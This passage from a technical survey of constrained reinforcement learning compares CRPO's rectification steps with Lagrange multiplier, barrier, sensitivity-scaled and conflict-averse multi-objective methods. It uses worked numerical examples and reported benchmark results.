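| 0.02 | 1 | 3 | 3.54 to 3.92 | 4.98 | 4.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.68 to 3.10 | 3.88 | 5.00 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 38 | 3.16 to 3.20 | 4.54 | 3.23 |
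| 0.002 | 0.02 | 42 | 2.98 to 3.02 | 4.40 | 3.05 |

The tolerance β sets the level around which the cost fluctuates. Raising β from 0 to 1 raises the average cost of the accepted policies from 2.77 to 3.73, almost as much as the increase in β. At β = 1, every accepted policy exceeds the cost limit and earns more reward than any feasible policy could.

Xu and colleagues found that the tolerance mattered much less in Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, where values from 0.5 to 10 gave nearly identical learning curves. An Acrobot episode lasts 500 steps, and each step can add 1 to a cost, so a tolerance of 10 is small compared with the possible total. In the running example, no policy has a cost above 10, so any tolerance of 7 or more would switch rectification off.

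The step size α determines how far the cost swings. With α = 0.1, the agent keeps returning to its starting cost of 5, and each rectification step overshoots so far that the accepted policies earn only 3.88 on average. With α = 0.002, the swings almost disappear, but if β stays at 0.2, the cost settles just under 3.2 and every accepted policy breaks the limit. The agent gets close to the best feasible policy only when α and β are both small, so Xu and colleagues shrink both as T grows.

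Smaller steps increase the total violation during learning, measured by adding up each policy's excess over the limit. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, the total is about 5 before the agent's first accepted policy. With α = 0.002 and β = 0.02, it is about 42, because the agent passes through ten times as many unsafe policies before then.

Neither setting changes the share of policies that the algorithm accepts, which is five out of nine in every row. For the log-odds to return to the same value, the increases and decreases must cancel. At α = 0.02, five reward steps add 5 × 0.16 = 0.8, and four rectification steps subtract 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The ratio of rectification steps to reward steps, 4/5, also gives an estimate of the best Lagrange multiplier, which CRPO never computes. *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* (Nesterov, 2023) shows that for convex problems, the total size of the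 constraint steps divided by that of the objective steps approximates this multiplier. In the running example the multiplier is 0.8, the weight at which the penalty for choosing "fast" more often exactly cancels the extra reward.

### Softer switching

According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the later method PCRPO switches more gradually than CRPO because CRPO tends to oscillate between reward and cost updates. *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* (2025) analyses a gradual switch for convex problems. Each step follows a mixture of the objective and the constraint, and the weight on the constraint rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the violation approaches the tolerance.

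In the running example, if the weight rises from 0 at a cost of 2.7 to 1 at a cost of 3.2, the policy would settle under this rule at a cost of about 2.92. There the weight on the cost is 4/9, and the two parts of the step cancel. However, the designer has to choose the width of the range over which the weight rises. At the same step size, a range of 0.2 instead of 0.5 would be too narrow to stop the oscillation.

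### Origins in optimisation

The switching rule is much older than CRPO. Ablaev, Beznosikov and colleagues credit it to Polyak in *About some works of Boris Polyak on convergence of gradient methods* (2023), and the usual reference is his paper *A general method for solving extremal problems* (1967). Polyak's method minimises a convex function under a convex constraint. If the current point satisfies the constraint well enough, the method takes a "productive" step to reduce the objective. Otherwise, it takes a "non-productive" step to reduce the constraint value. Both kinds of step use subgradients, which replace gradients where a function has a kink.

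Ablaev and colleagues use a single number δ to set both the step sizes and the tolerance, so the two shrink together. They also note that with several constraints, a non-productive step can use any violated one and ignore the rest, which saves computation.

Polyak's method requires exact values of the objective and the constraint. Lan and Zhou (2016), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints*, adapted it to problems where only random samples are available, such as maximizing an investor's expected return while limiting the average loss in the worst outcomes. Their method, cooperative stochastic approximation (CSA), estimates the constraint from samples at each step. If the estimate is within a tolerance, CSA takes a step to improve the objective. Otherwise, it takes a step to lower the constraint value. For convex problems, after a number of steps proportional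 to 1/ε², CSA on average comes within ε of the best objective value and exceeds the limit by at most ε.

The three methods also differ in what they return. Polyak's method returns the accepted point with the best objective value. In the worked run above, that would be the accepted policy furthest over the limit, with a cost of 3.10. CSA returns a weighted average of the accepted points and can leave out the earliest ones. Averaging is safe in a convex problem because the constraint value at the average point is never higher than the average of the constraint values. Expected costs are not convex in the policy parameters, so averaging the parameters of several acceptable policies could produce an unacceptable one. Drawing one of the accepted policies at random avoids this problem because the expected cost of the draw is the average of their costs.

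Xu and colleagues, including Lan, say CRPO differs from CSA in that it handles nonconvex problems and several constraints. Basu and Nandy (2019), in *Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple Expectation Constraints*, had already extended CSA to several constraints in the convex case, choosing randomly among the violated ones. They also reported gaps in Lan and Zhou's original proof for CSA. They argued that Lan and Zhou had not fully accounted for the fact that each choice of step depends on random estimates at a point that itself depends on earlier random choices. They confirmed the original convergence rate with their own proof.

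CRPO's main contribution is therefore to extend the method to reinforcement learning, where neither the reward nor the costs are convex in the parameters. In the older proofs, convexity guarantees that a step on a violated constraint moves the current point towards the best feasible one. For tabular softmax policies, Xu and colleagues derive a similar guarantee from the natural policy gradient, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance. They can then prove that the output approaches the best feasible policy, whereas a general method for non-convex problems might stop at a policy that small changes cannot improve but larger ones could.

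## Rectification compared with Lagrange multipliers and penalties

Most methods for this problem are primal-dual, meaning that they update the policy and also learn a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. CRPO is a primal method and updates only the policy. Xu and colleagues argue that this avoids three drawbacks of multipliers, which respond to violations with a delay, have their own step size to tune, and can keep penalising cost after the policy is back within the limit.

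### How a multiplier responds to a violation

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, give the standard update for one constraint. With ν as the multiplier's step size, it is

λ ← max(0, λ + ν (J₁(π) − c)).

Each policy step then increases J₀(π) − λJ₁(π).

In the running example, "fast" has 0.8 more reward and 1 more cost than "slow". With a policy step size of 0.02, each policy step changes the log-odds of "fast" by 0.2 × (0.8 − λ), so the policy becomes safer only while λ is above 0.8. The table follows a run that starts at p = 0.5 with λ = 0 and ν = 0.1.

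| Updates so far | Multiplier λ | Expected total cost (limit 3) | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 5.91 | 6.73 |
| 8 | 2.05 | 4.68 | 5.75 |
| 11 | 2.36 | 2.76 | 4.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.85 | 2.68 |
| 21 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 2.42 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.68 | 2.54 |
| 35 | 0 | 2.98 | 4.38 |
| 43 | 0.91 | 5.10 | 6.08 |

The policy starts above the limit, and its cost keeps rising for four updates because the multiplier is still too small. The agent runs 11 policies over the limit before reaching one below it, with a total excess cost of 23.6. With the same starting policy and policy step size, CRPO takes four rectification steps to reach its first accepted policy, with a total excess cost of about 5.

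The multiplier's step size, ν, determines how long the delay lasts. Since λ starts at 0 and grows by ν times each excess, the excesses must add up to 0.8/ν before the policy begins to turn, which is 8 for ν = 0.1 and 80 for ν = 0.01. A large ν makes the policy overshoot. With ν = 1, the policy is within the limit after four updates, but its cost then drops as low as 0.18 and stays below the limit for 23 updates.

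The table also shows that λ comes down late. When the policy first meets the limit, λ is 2.36, almost three times the 0.8 at which reward and cost balance. It takes another ten updates to fall below 0.8. Meanwhile the policy becomes more cautious, and its reward falls to 2.42, compared with 4.4 for the best feasible policy.

The multiplier is zero by update 24, so nothing slows the policy as it approaches the limit again, and it crosses the limit at update 36. After that, the cost swings between about 1 and 5 roughly every 35 updates without settling.

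Knowing the right multiplier in advance would not solve this. At λ = 0.8, the penalised total is 2 + 8p − 0.8 × (10p − 3), which equals 4.4 for every p. All the policies score the same, so a fixed weight can't identify the best one. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) call the belief that it can "the scalarization fallacy". They explain that a fixed weight removes the constraint, and with it the need to randomise.

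### CRPO's experiments on Cartpole and Acrobot

Xu and colleagues tested their argument on two small simulated tasks, each with two constraints. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. It earns a reward of 1 for each step, up to 200, and the episode ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees. One cost is the number of steps the cart spends in any of five narrow zones of the track. The other is the number of steps with a tilt above 6 degrees.

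In Acrobot, the agent applies torque to the joint of a two-link pendulum and receives a reward of 1 whenever the free end is at a set height. It incurs the first cost if it applies a torque of +1 while the first link swings anticlockwise, and the second cost if it applies that torque while the second link swings anticlockwise relative to the first.

The policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. Both CRPO and the primal-dual baseline used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can change the action probabilities. CRPO's tolerance was 0.5 in both tasks. For the baseline, Xu and colleagues started the multiplier at 0, tried step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.01, and reported the one that worked best in each task.

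Xu and colleagues report learning curves averaged over ten random seeds. Unconstrained TRPO earned the most reward but broke the limits. CRPO brought the costs below their limits much sooner than the baseline did, then kept them almost exactly at the limits. The baseline also met the constraints by the end, but during training it held the costs too low or let them rise too high, and it earned less reward.

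This is the pattern we would expect if the argument is right. The step-size search also supports the claim about tuning. The best step size was 0.005 on Cartpole and 0.0005 on Acrobot, a tenfold difference between two simple tasks, while CRPO used the same tolerance in both.

The experiments include only one primal-dual method, and its multiplier starts at zero, where the initial delay is longest, so they don't show that rectification beats multipliers in general. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel had already proposed a faster multiplier in 2020. It uses PID control, a standard engineering technique that responds to the current error and its trend as well as its accumulated total. Xu and colleagues cite this method but do not test it.

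Averaging over ten runs can also hide oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. The average over several runs looked stable, but in a single run the agent alternated between walking normally, which exceeded the limit, and lying on the ground, which earned little reward.

### ReLOAD: making the current policy converge

Common primal-dual methods guarantee only that the agent's average behaviour over training approaches the best feasible behaviour. The final policy may be at any point in the cycle, and averaging neural network parameters does not produce the average behaviour.

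ReLOAD, short for Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Ascent-Descent, keeps the multiplier but updates both it and the policy using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the running example, the policy step replaces λ with 2λ − λ′, where λ′ is the previous multiplier. This is a simple forecast of the next multiplier. While λ is rising, the forecast is higher than λ, so the policy turns earlier. The multiplier step uses a similar forecast of the next violation.

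Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game in which one player chooses x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0. With ordinary gradient steps, the players circle this point and drift outwards at any step size, while with the optimistic gradient they spiral in. The running example behaves the same way near its best policy. With the step sizes in the table, each ordinary update enlarges a small swing by about 2%, and each optimistic update shrinks it by about 2%.

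The policy and the multiplier must both use the optimistic gradient. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that in some problems the process fails to converge if only one of them does. A designer therefore can't change only the multiplier's update and leave an existing reinforcement learning algorithm as it is.

Moskovitz and colleagues' convergence proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Expected totals are linear in these frequencies, which makes the problem convex. The totals are not linear in a neural network's parameters, so for networks they rely on experiments.

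ReLOAD weakens the case for rectification by showing that Lagrange multiplier methods do not have to oscillate. CRPO also oscillates, although much less than the plain multiplier method in the earlier worked run.

### Penalising cost before the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, object to any method that waits for a violation before it acts. They mainly criticize the Lagrange multiplier, which they say reacts late and offers no resistance as the policy approaches the limit. They also say that alternating between the reward and the constraints can make network training unstable, a criticism that would apply to CRPO.

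Both this problem and the one Xu and colleagues complain about, that a multiplier penalises for too long, occur in the run above at different times. From update 11 to update 21, the multiplier is too large for a policy that already meets the limit. From update 24 to update 35, it is zero while the cost climbs back towards the limit.

The proactive method replaces the multiplier with a barrier, a penalty that grows as the policy nears the limit from the safe side. When the policy's cost is below the limit by a margin m, the penalty is −(1/τ) log m, where τ is a constant chosen by the designer. The penalty rises with cost at a rate of 1/(τm), which grows as the margin shrinks. The logarithm would become infinite at the limit, so Yang and colleagues continue the penalty as a straight line with slope τ for margins below 1/τ² and for violations.

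In the running example, the policy settles where this rate equals the extra reward per unit of cost, which is 0.8. This gives a margin of 1.25/τ. With τ = 5, the margin is 0.25, the cost is 2.75 and the reward is 4.2, which is 0.2 less than the best feasible reward. This loss is exactly 1/τ, which matches a bound that Yang and colleagues prove. Their bound on the loss is the number of constraints divided by τ, plus a term for a second component of the method.

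A larger τ brings the policy closer to the limit but makes the barrier steeper. With τ = 5, the policy settles at the policy step size of 0.02. With τ = 20, the margin shrinks to about 0.06, and the step size must be below about 0.0075 to avoid oscillation. If τ is below 0.8, the penalty never grows as fast as the reward, and the agent chooses "fast" every time, as it did with the fixed penalty of one half. The barrier removes the delay but requires a safety margin and adds a constant to tune.

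The second component is an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the algorithm adds to the environment's reward to direct exploration towards the region where the constraint matters. The bonus takes effect near the limit and is largest for actions that strongly affect the cost relative to the remaining margin.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that earn reward for moving but have a speed limit. They set each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent. The table compares three of the seven methods over six runs. TRPO-Lagrangian combines TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and IPO is an earlier barrier method. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

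| Robot (cost limit) | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward | Cost | IPO: reward | Cost | Proactive: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1307 | 259 ± 40 | 1096 | 247 ± 10 | 1342 | 239 ± 3 |
| Walker (333) | 2785 | 295 ± 61 | 3138 | 344 ± 8 | 3572 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant (465) | 3444 | 467 ± 110 | 3966 | 505 ± 25 | 3752 | 449 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3303 | 515 ± 294 | 3835 | 476 ± 29 | 3747 | 432 ± 16 |

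The proactive method keeps its average cost below the limit on all four robots, and it earns more reward than any other method that does. Its costs also vary far less than those of TRPO-Lagrangian. A barrier alone doesn't explain these results, because IPO also has one and exceeds the limit on three of the four robots. The difference must come from the form of the barrier, the intrinsic reward or other details of training.

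Yang and colleagues also state that, whatever the initial policy, their method's advantage over Lagrangian methods in cumulative violations grows without bound. This can't always be true if only cost above the limit counts as a violation, because a Lagrangian run that never exceeds the limit has no violations to avoid.

### Scaling the correction to the constraint's sensitivity

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), by Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the multiplier and adds a second penalty weight that is active only during a violation. This resembles rectification, but a CSPO update still depends on the reward.

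The size of the extra weight comes from a geometric argument. Let g be the policy's excess cost and s the steepness of the cost, meaning how fast it changes with the policy parameters. If the cost were a straight line, the shortest move back to the limit would have length g/s. CSPO aims for a fraction κ of that move (written α in the paper), because estimates from samples are too noisy to justify a full correction. This leads to an effective multiplier of

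λ + κg/s² during a violation, and λ otherwise.

The extra weight is small where the cost is steep, because a small parameter change there changes the cost a lot, and it is large where the cost is flat. In the running example, with the log-odds as the only parameter, the steepness is 10p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the excess is 2 and the steepness is 2.5, so with κ = 0.3 the extra weight is about 0.1. At p = 0.9 the excess is 6 but the steepness is only 0.9, so the extra weight is about 2.2. The agent therefore gets a large correction at p = 0.9, where a plain multiplier would move it slowly.

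The extra term is zero for every policy within the limit, so it does not change which feasible policies satisfy the optimality conditions. Because the estimates of steepness are noisy, Belouadah and colleagues clip extreme weights and average them over time. They warn that the scaling may work less well when costs are rare or change abruptly.

They also propose three measures of how an algorithm recovers from violations. Time to safety is the number of training epochs from the start of a violation until the policy is back within the limit. Reward preservation is the reward after recovery divided by the reward before it. Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which the policy exceeds the limit, excluding the first 30% of training.

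CSPO was tested on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five runs of 500 epochs for each task. PPO-Lagrangian is the same algorithm with κ = 0, so comparing the two isolates the effect of CSPO's extra term. APPO adds a quadratic penalty but doesn't scale it by steepness.

| Task | Time to safety: CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | APPO | Violations: CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
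| PointGoal | 3.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 66 | 112 | 116 |
| PointButton | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 104 | 83 | 145 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 123 | 122 | 139 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 26.3 | 3.2 | 40 | 110 | 84 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 20.7 | 3.0 | 13 | 83 | 129 |

CSPO recovers faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, including the four not shown, but APPO recovers faster than CSPO on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Belouadah and colleagues attribute CSPO's slower recoveries to its caution in steep regions, where a strong correction would sacrifice reward. CSPO's reward preservation is close to 1 on most tasks. On Hopper it is 1.00, compared with 0.82 for PPO-Lagrangian.

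Faster recovery does not always mean fewer violations. On Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian break the limit about equally often, and on PointButton CSPO breaks it more often.

At the end of training, CSPO's typical cost was within the limit on every task, and on the four navigation tasks it earned more reward than any other method that met the limit. On HalfCheetah it earned 2,008, less than the 2,871 earned by FOCOPS, which also met the limit.

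Belouadah and colleagues also varied the multiplier's starting value and step size, and found PPO-Lagrangian much more sensitive to both than CSPO. Their result, from different tasks and a different optimiser, supports Xu and colleagues' claim that plain multipliers are hard to tune. However, CSPO has its own constant, κ, which was 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion in the reported results.

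These tests include the PID-controlled multiplier that Xu and colleagues left out. It took 8.9 epochs to recover on Ant and 9.3 on HalfCheetah, compared with 14.0 and 26.3 for PPO-Lagrangian. PID control can therefore remove much of a plain multiplier's delay without rectification.

Neither Belouadah and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues include CRPO in their comparisons, so these results do not show how it would rank. The most similar method in the CSPO tests is C-TRPO, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost whenever the policy is unsafe. C-TRPO met the cost limit on all five locomotion tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, with costs between 28 and 35. It also changes the trust region while the policy is safe, so its results are only weak evidence about the effect of switching alone.

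### When no multiplier leads to the best policy

All these multiplier methods rely on strong duality, which means that the best feasible reward equals the minimum over multipliers λ of the maximum over policies π of J₀(π) − λ(J₁(π) − c). Strong duality holds for an ordinary CMDP with a strictly safe policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that it can fail when the environment's behavior is uncertain and the limit must hold in the worst case. Primal-dual methods may then miss the best feasible policy, which is a reason to use rectification even if it is no faster.

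This can happen in a small two-step problem. In the first step, the agent chooses "left" with probability p and gets a reward of 1, or chooses "right" and gets no reward. One of these choices leads to a second state and the other ends the run, but the designer does not know which one continues the run. In the second state, the agent chooses "fast" with probability q, which gives a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or "slow", which gives no reward and no cost. There is no discounting.

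The agent reaches the second state with probability p in one version of the environment and 1 − p in the other. The worst case for reward is the version in which it gets there less often, and the worst case for cost is the one in which it gets there more often:

worst-case reward = p + 2q × min(p, 1 − p),

worst-case cost = q × max(p, 1 − p).

Suppose the limit on worst-case cost is 0.4. The table compares the best policy within this limit with two others.

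| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost | Reward minus cost (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, q = 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.8 (best within the limit) | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| p = 0.5, q = 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

No multiplier makes the middle policy optimal. If λ is below 1, the policy with q = 1 scores highest, and it breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, the policy with q = 0 scores highest, and it gives up 0.3 of the reward. At λ = 1 these two tie, and both score higher than the middle policy. A method that finds the best policy for each multiplier would therefore switch between an unsafe policy and an overcautious one, however carefully it adjusted λ.

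Choosing the unsafe policy 80% of the time and the overcautious one 20% of the time would give an average reward of 1.4 and an average cost of 0.4. In a known environment, some single policy always has the same expected totals as such a mixture, which is why strong duality holds there. Here no single policy does, because the worst case depends on the policy. The mixture meets the limit only on average, and 80% of the time the agent would run a policy that breaks it.

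Rectification does not need a multiplier, so the gap between 1.3 and 1.4 does not affect it. If each step uses the action values from the relevant worst case, then near the middle policy both reward steps and rectification steps push p towards 0.5 from either side. Reward steps raise q and rectification steps lower it, so switching between them keeps the worst-case cost near 0.4. With small steps and a small tolerance, the algorithm stays close to the best policy. This result depends on the rewards and costs in the example, and a guarantee for uncertain environments in general needs its own proof.

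## Several objectives under the same constraints

CRPO increases a single total reward, but many tasks have several. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong et al., 2025) gives the example of a legged robot that should reach its goals, use little energy and avoid collisions. A designer can set a limit on collisions, but may not know how much extra energy the robot should use to reach its goals more reliably. Rectification steps work as before because they ignore reward. Reward steps need a new rule because increasing one reward may reduce another.

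### Safe Pareto optimality

Let R₁(π), R₂(π) and so on be the expected total rewards of a policy π. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every total reward and better on at least one. A policy is safe Pareto optimal if it is within all the limits and no other policy within the limits dominates it. The safe Pareto frontier is the set of all such policies.

Suppose the agent in the running example is a survey robot with two rewards, the original one for distance and a new one for photographs. At each step, "fast" earns 0.5 for photographs, because the robot passes more sights, and "slow" earns 0.2. A third action, "stop", earns 0.4 for photographs and nothing for distance, and has zero cost. The limit on total cost is still 3.

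| Policy | Distance | Photographs | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% fast, 70% slow | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3 | Safe Pareto optimal |
| 30% fast, 70% stop | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3 | Safe Pareto optimal |
| 20% fast, 80% slow | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2 | Safe, but the first policy dominates it |
| 40% fast, 60% slow | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4 | Unsafe, and dominates the first policy |
| 100% fast | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10 | Unsafe, and dominates every other policy |

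The policy with 30% "fast" and 70% "slow" is safe Pareto optimal, even though two unsafe policies in the table earn more of both rewards. If the comparison included unsafe policies, "always fast" would be the only Pareto optimal policy.

The safe frontier consists of every policy that chooses "fast" 30% of the time and divides the other 70% between "slow" and "stop". The definition does not rank these policies, so the designer needs another criterion to choose among them. The most common one is a weighted sum of the rewards. In this example, a higher weight on distance selects "slow" for the whole 70%, and a higher weight on photographs selects "stop". With equal weights, every policy on the frontier scores 7.3, so no choice of weights singles out a policy in between.

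A max-min criterion maximises the smallest total reward. Here that means a mix of 30% "fast", 32.5% "slow" and 37.5% "stop", which gives a total of 3.65 on each reward. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) combine this criterion with explicit constraints in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, and describe it as a way to promote fairness between objectives.

### Conflicting gradients

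The agent has to reach the designer's preferred policy in small steps. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the gradient of the distance reward is (4, 0), and the gradient of the photograph reward is (−1, 1). A small step changes each reward by approximately the inner product of the step and that reward's gradient (the sum of the products of matching entries). The inner product of the two gradients is −4, so a small step along either one reduces the other reward. Gradients with a negative inner product are said to conflict.

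A step along the mean of the two gradients, (1.5, 0.5), still reduces the photograph reward. The mean's inner product with the distance gradient is 6, but its inner product with the photograph gradient is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.

This happens partly because the distance gradient is almost three times as long and dominates the mean. A weighted mean would improve both rewards if distance got between 20% and 33% of the weight. But the gradients change after every update, so weights that work now may fail later.

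Some conflicts between objectives may not need to be avoided, since a temporary loss on one objective may be harmless. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a weighted sum of the objectives leads to a Pareto optimal policy in the tabular setting, but they object that with neural networks it can get stuck at a poor policy. In a toy problem with two objectives, they show that the weighted sum fails to reach the optimal set from some starting points, while their own method reaches it from every starting point they tried. Gu and colleagues mention work in which weighted sums were competitive. The case for conflict-averse steps is therefore strongest for neural networks, although the main guarantees for CR-MOPO apply to the tabular setting.

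### The max-min problem for the reward step

CR-MOPO gives each objective a preference weight ξᵢ and looks for a step that makes the smallest weighted improvement as large as possible:

maximise over d: minᵢ ξᵢ (Rᵢ(θ + d) − Rᵢ(θ)),

where θ stands for the policy parameters and d for the change in them. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies keeps the step small. Unlike the criterion of Park and colleagues, this minimum applies to the gains from a single step, so the agent may improve both rewards equally even if one is already much higher.

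Gu and colleagues simplify the problem in two ways. They replace each improvement by its linear approximation, gᵢ·d, where gᵢ is the gradient of reward i. They also replace the limit on divergence by a penalty that uses the Fisher information matrix F. They then add another penalty to keep the step close to the weighted sum of the gradients, v₀ = Σ ξᵢgᵢ, an idea they take from earlier work on training one model for several tasks. The result is

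maximise over d: minᵢ { ξᵢ gᵢ·d − (ψ₁/2) dᵀFd − (ψ₂/2) ‖d − v₀‖² }.

The constant ψ₁ controls how far the policy may change, and ψ₂ controls how far the step may depart from v₀.

A neural network can have many thousands of parameters, so solving for d directly would be expensive. The dual problem has only one unknown per objective. The smallest of several numbers equals the smallest weighted average of them, over all non-negative weights wᵢ that sum to one. The expression is concave in d and linear in the weights, so the maximum and minimum can change places without changing the solution. For fixed weights, let g_w = Σ wᵢξᵢgᵢ. The best step is then

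d = (ψ₁F + ψ₂I)⁻¹ (g_w + ψ₂v₀),

where I is the identity matrix. The algorithm substitutes this back and finds the weights that minimise the result.

In the two-gradient example, let ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0.5, leave out the Fisher term and set ψ₂ = 0.5. Then v₀ is the mean (1.5, 0.5), the step is d = v₀ + 2g_w, and the dual problem is to minimise g_w·v₀ + ‖g_w‖². If w is the weight on distance, this equals 6.5w² + 0.5w, which is smallest at w = 0. All the dual weight goes to photographs, so g_w = 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5) and

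d = (1.5, 0.5) + 2 × (−0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 1.5).

Its inner products with the two gradients are 2 and 1, so both rewards improve. The distance gradient still contributes through v₀. The final step is 0.5 times the distance gradient plus 1.5 times the photograph gradient, so distance gets 25% of the weight, which is within the 20% to 33% range.

The result depends on ψ₂.

| ψ₂ | Step | Change in distance | Change in photographs |
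|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | (1.5, 0.5) | 6 | −1 |
| 2 | (1.25, 0.75) | 5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | (0.92, 4.62) | 3.7 | 3.7 |

A "conflict-averse" method can therefore still produce conflicts. Here, both rewards improve only if ψ₂ is below 1. The threshold also depends on the units of the rewards. If the designer doubles the distance reward, its gradient becomes (8, 0), and with ψ₂ = 0.5 the step becomes (2.5, 1.5), which reduces the photograph reward again. CR-MOPO has no multiplier step size to tune, but the designer still has to choose ψ₁ and ψ₂.

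In the 2025 published version, Gu and colleagues note that the zero step never conflicts with any gradient. It can also be the solution. If the gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), no step improves both rewards. When ψ₂ is at most 1, the step is zero and the policy doesn't change. When ψ₂ is larger, the agent keeps improving on distance while getting worse on photographs.

### Noisy gradients and momentum

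The agent estimates gradients from a limited number of runs, and the conflict-averse weights depend on the same noisy estimates. Gu and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Zhou and colleagues that such methods may fail to reach a Pareto optimal policy because the errors in the weights and the gradients are correlated.

A small calculation shows how the correlation biases the step. Suppose the true gradient of one reward is 1, but the agent's estimate is 3 half the time and −1 the other half. When the estimate is −1, the reward appears to be getting worse, so the rule gives it a weight of 0.75. When the estimate is 3, the rule gives it a weight of 0.25. The average contribution to the step is

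0.5 × (0.25 × 3) + 0.5 × (0.75 × −1) = 0.

The average weight is 0.5 and the average gradient is 1, so the contribution should have been 0.5. The noise removes this reward from the average step altogether.

CR-MOPO can reduce the bias by mixing each new set of weights with the previous set. If λₖ is the new set of final weights on the gradients and μ is a momentum coefficient between 0 and 1, the algorithm uses

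λ̂ₖ = μλ̂ₖ₋₁ + (1 − μ)λₖ.

The old weights do not depend on the newest errors. With μ = 0.9 and an average old weight of 0.5, the contribution in the example rises from 0 to 0.45. But the weights respond more slowly when the conflict between the objectives really changes. The alternative is to make the gradient estimates more accurate, for example with many more temporal-difference updates per iteration, but this requires more data.

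### One iteration of CR-MOPO

The rest of the algorithm follows CRPO. In each iteration, the agent estimates the current policy's action values for every reward and every cost. It averages the cost values over sampled states and actions to estimate each total cost, then compares each estimate with its limit plus the tolerance β. If no estimate exceeds this threshold, the algorithm adds the policy to the accepted set, calculates the conflict-averse weights, smooths them with momentum and takes a reward step. Otherwise, it takes a natural policy gradient step to reduce one of the costs that exceeds its threshold. At the end, it returns a random policy from the accepted set.

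In the tabular setting, the reward step is the same as CRPO's, except that the weighted sum Σ λᵢQᵢ replaces Q₀. Here Qᵢ is the action-value function of reward i. Gu and colleagues prove bounds on the reward loss and constraint violation of the returned policy in this setting.

The survey robot shows a limitation of handling rewards and cost in separate steps. At every policy on its safe frontier, both rewards increase with the probability of "fast", so their gradients do not conflict. The robot still faces a trade-off between distance and photographs, but only because the cost limit prevents it from choosing "fast" more often. The reward step does not use the cost, so it does not account for this trade-off. It increases the probability of "fast", and the next rectification step reduces it again.

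The final balance between "slow" and "stop" then depends on the weights and the starting policy. Rectification doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, because neither action has a cost. Reward steps with equal weights don't change it either, because both actions have the same sum of rewards. A robot that starts with "slow" and "stop" equally likely therefore ends up with totals near 3.7 for distance and 3.6 for photographs, while one that starts with mostly "slow" ends up elsewhere on the frontier. Both outcomes are close to safe Pareto optimal, which is all the method is designed to achieve.

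### Three ways to treat safety

Reward and safety can conflict just as two rewards can. Suppose the only reward has gradient (4, 0) and the cost falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). A designer can let the constraint override the reward, treat the cost as one more objective, or combine the two gradients only near the limit. These approaches use the following steps.

| Step | Direction | Change in reward | Reduction in cost |
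|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | (4, 0) | 16 | −4 |
| Cost only | (−1, 1) | −4 | 2 |
| Conflict-averse, ψ₂ = 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 1 |
| Average of projections | (1, 1.5) | 4 | 0.5 |

When a constraint is violated, CRPO and CR-MOPO update the policy only to reduce the cost, even if every reward falls. Otherwise, they take a reward step, which can increase the cost by any amount the step size allows.

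Gu and colleagues also propose a soft version of their algorithm, CR-MOPO-S, which treats the cost as one more objective in the conflict-averse step, with a weight such as 1. They hope this will bring the policy well inside the safe region, where it can improve the reward without repeatedly crossing the limit. They compare this to a runner who keeps to the middle of the road and so wastes no effort getting back onto it.

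The risk with a conflict-averse step is that the limit does not affect it. In the original running example, "fast" has more reward and more cost than "slow". If low cost is just another objective, every policy from "always slow" to "always fast" is Pareto optimal. With equal weights and ψ₂ at 4 or below, the conflict-averse step is zero everywhere, so an agent that starts at p = 0.5 stays there with a total cost of 5. If ψ₂ is larger, the agent moves towards "always slow", whatever the limit is. A conflict-averse step can improve safety where reward and safety are compatible, but it needs a separate check to enforce a limit.

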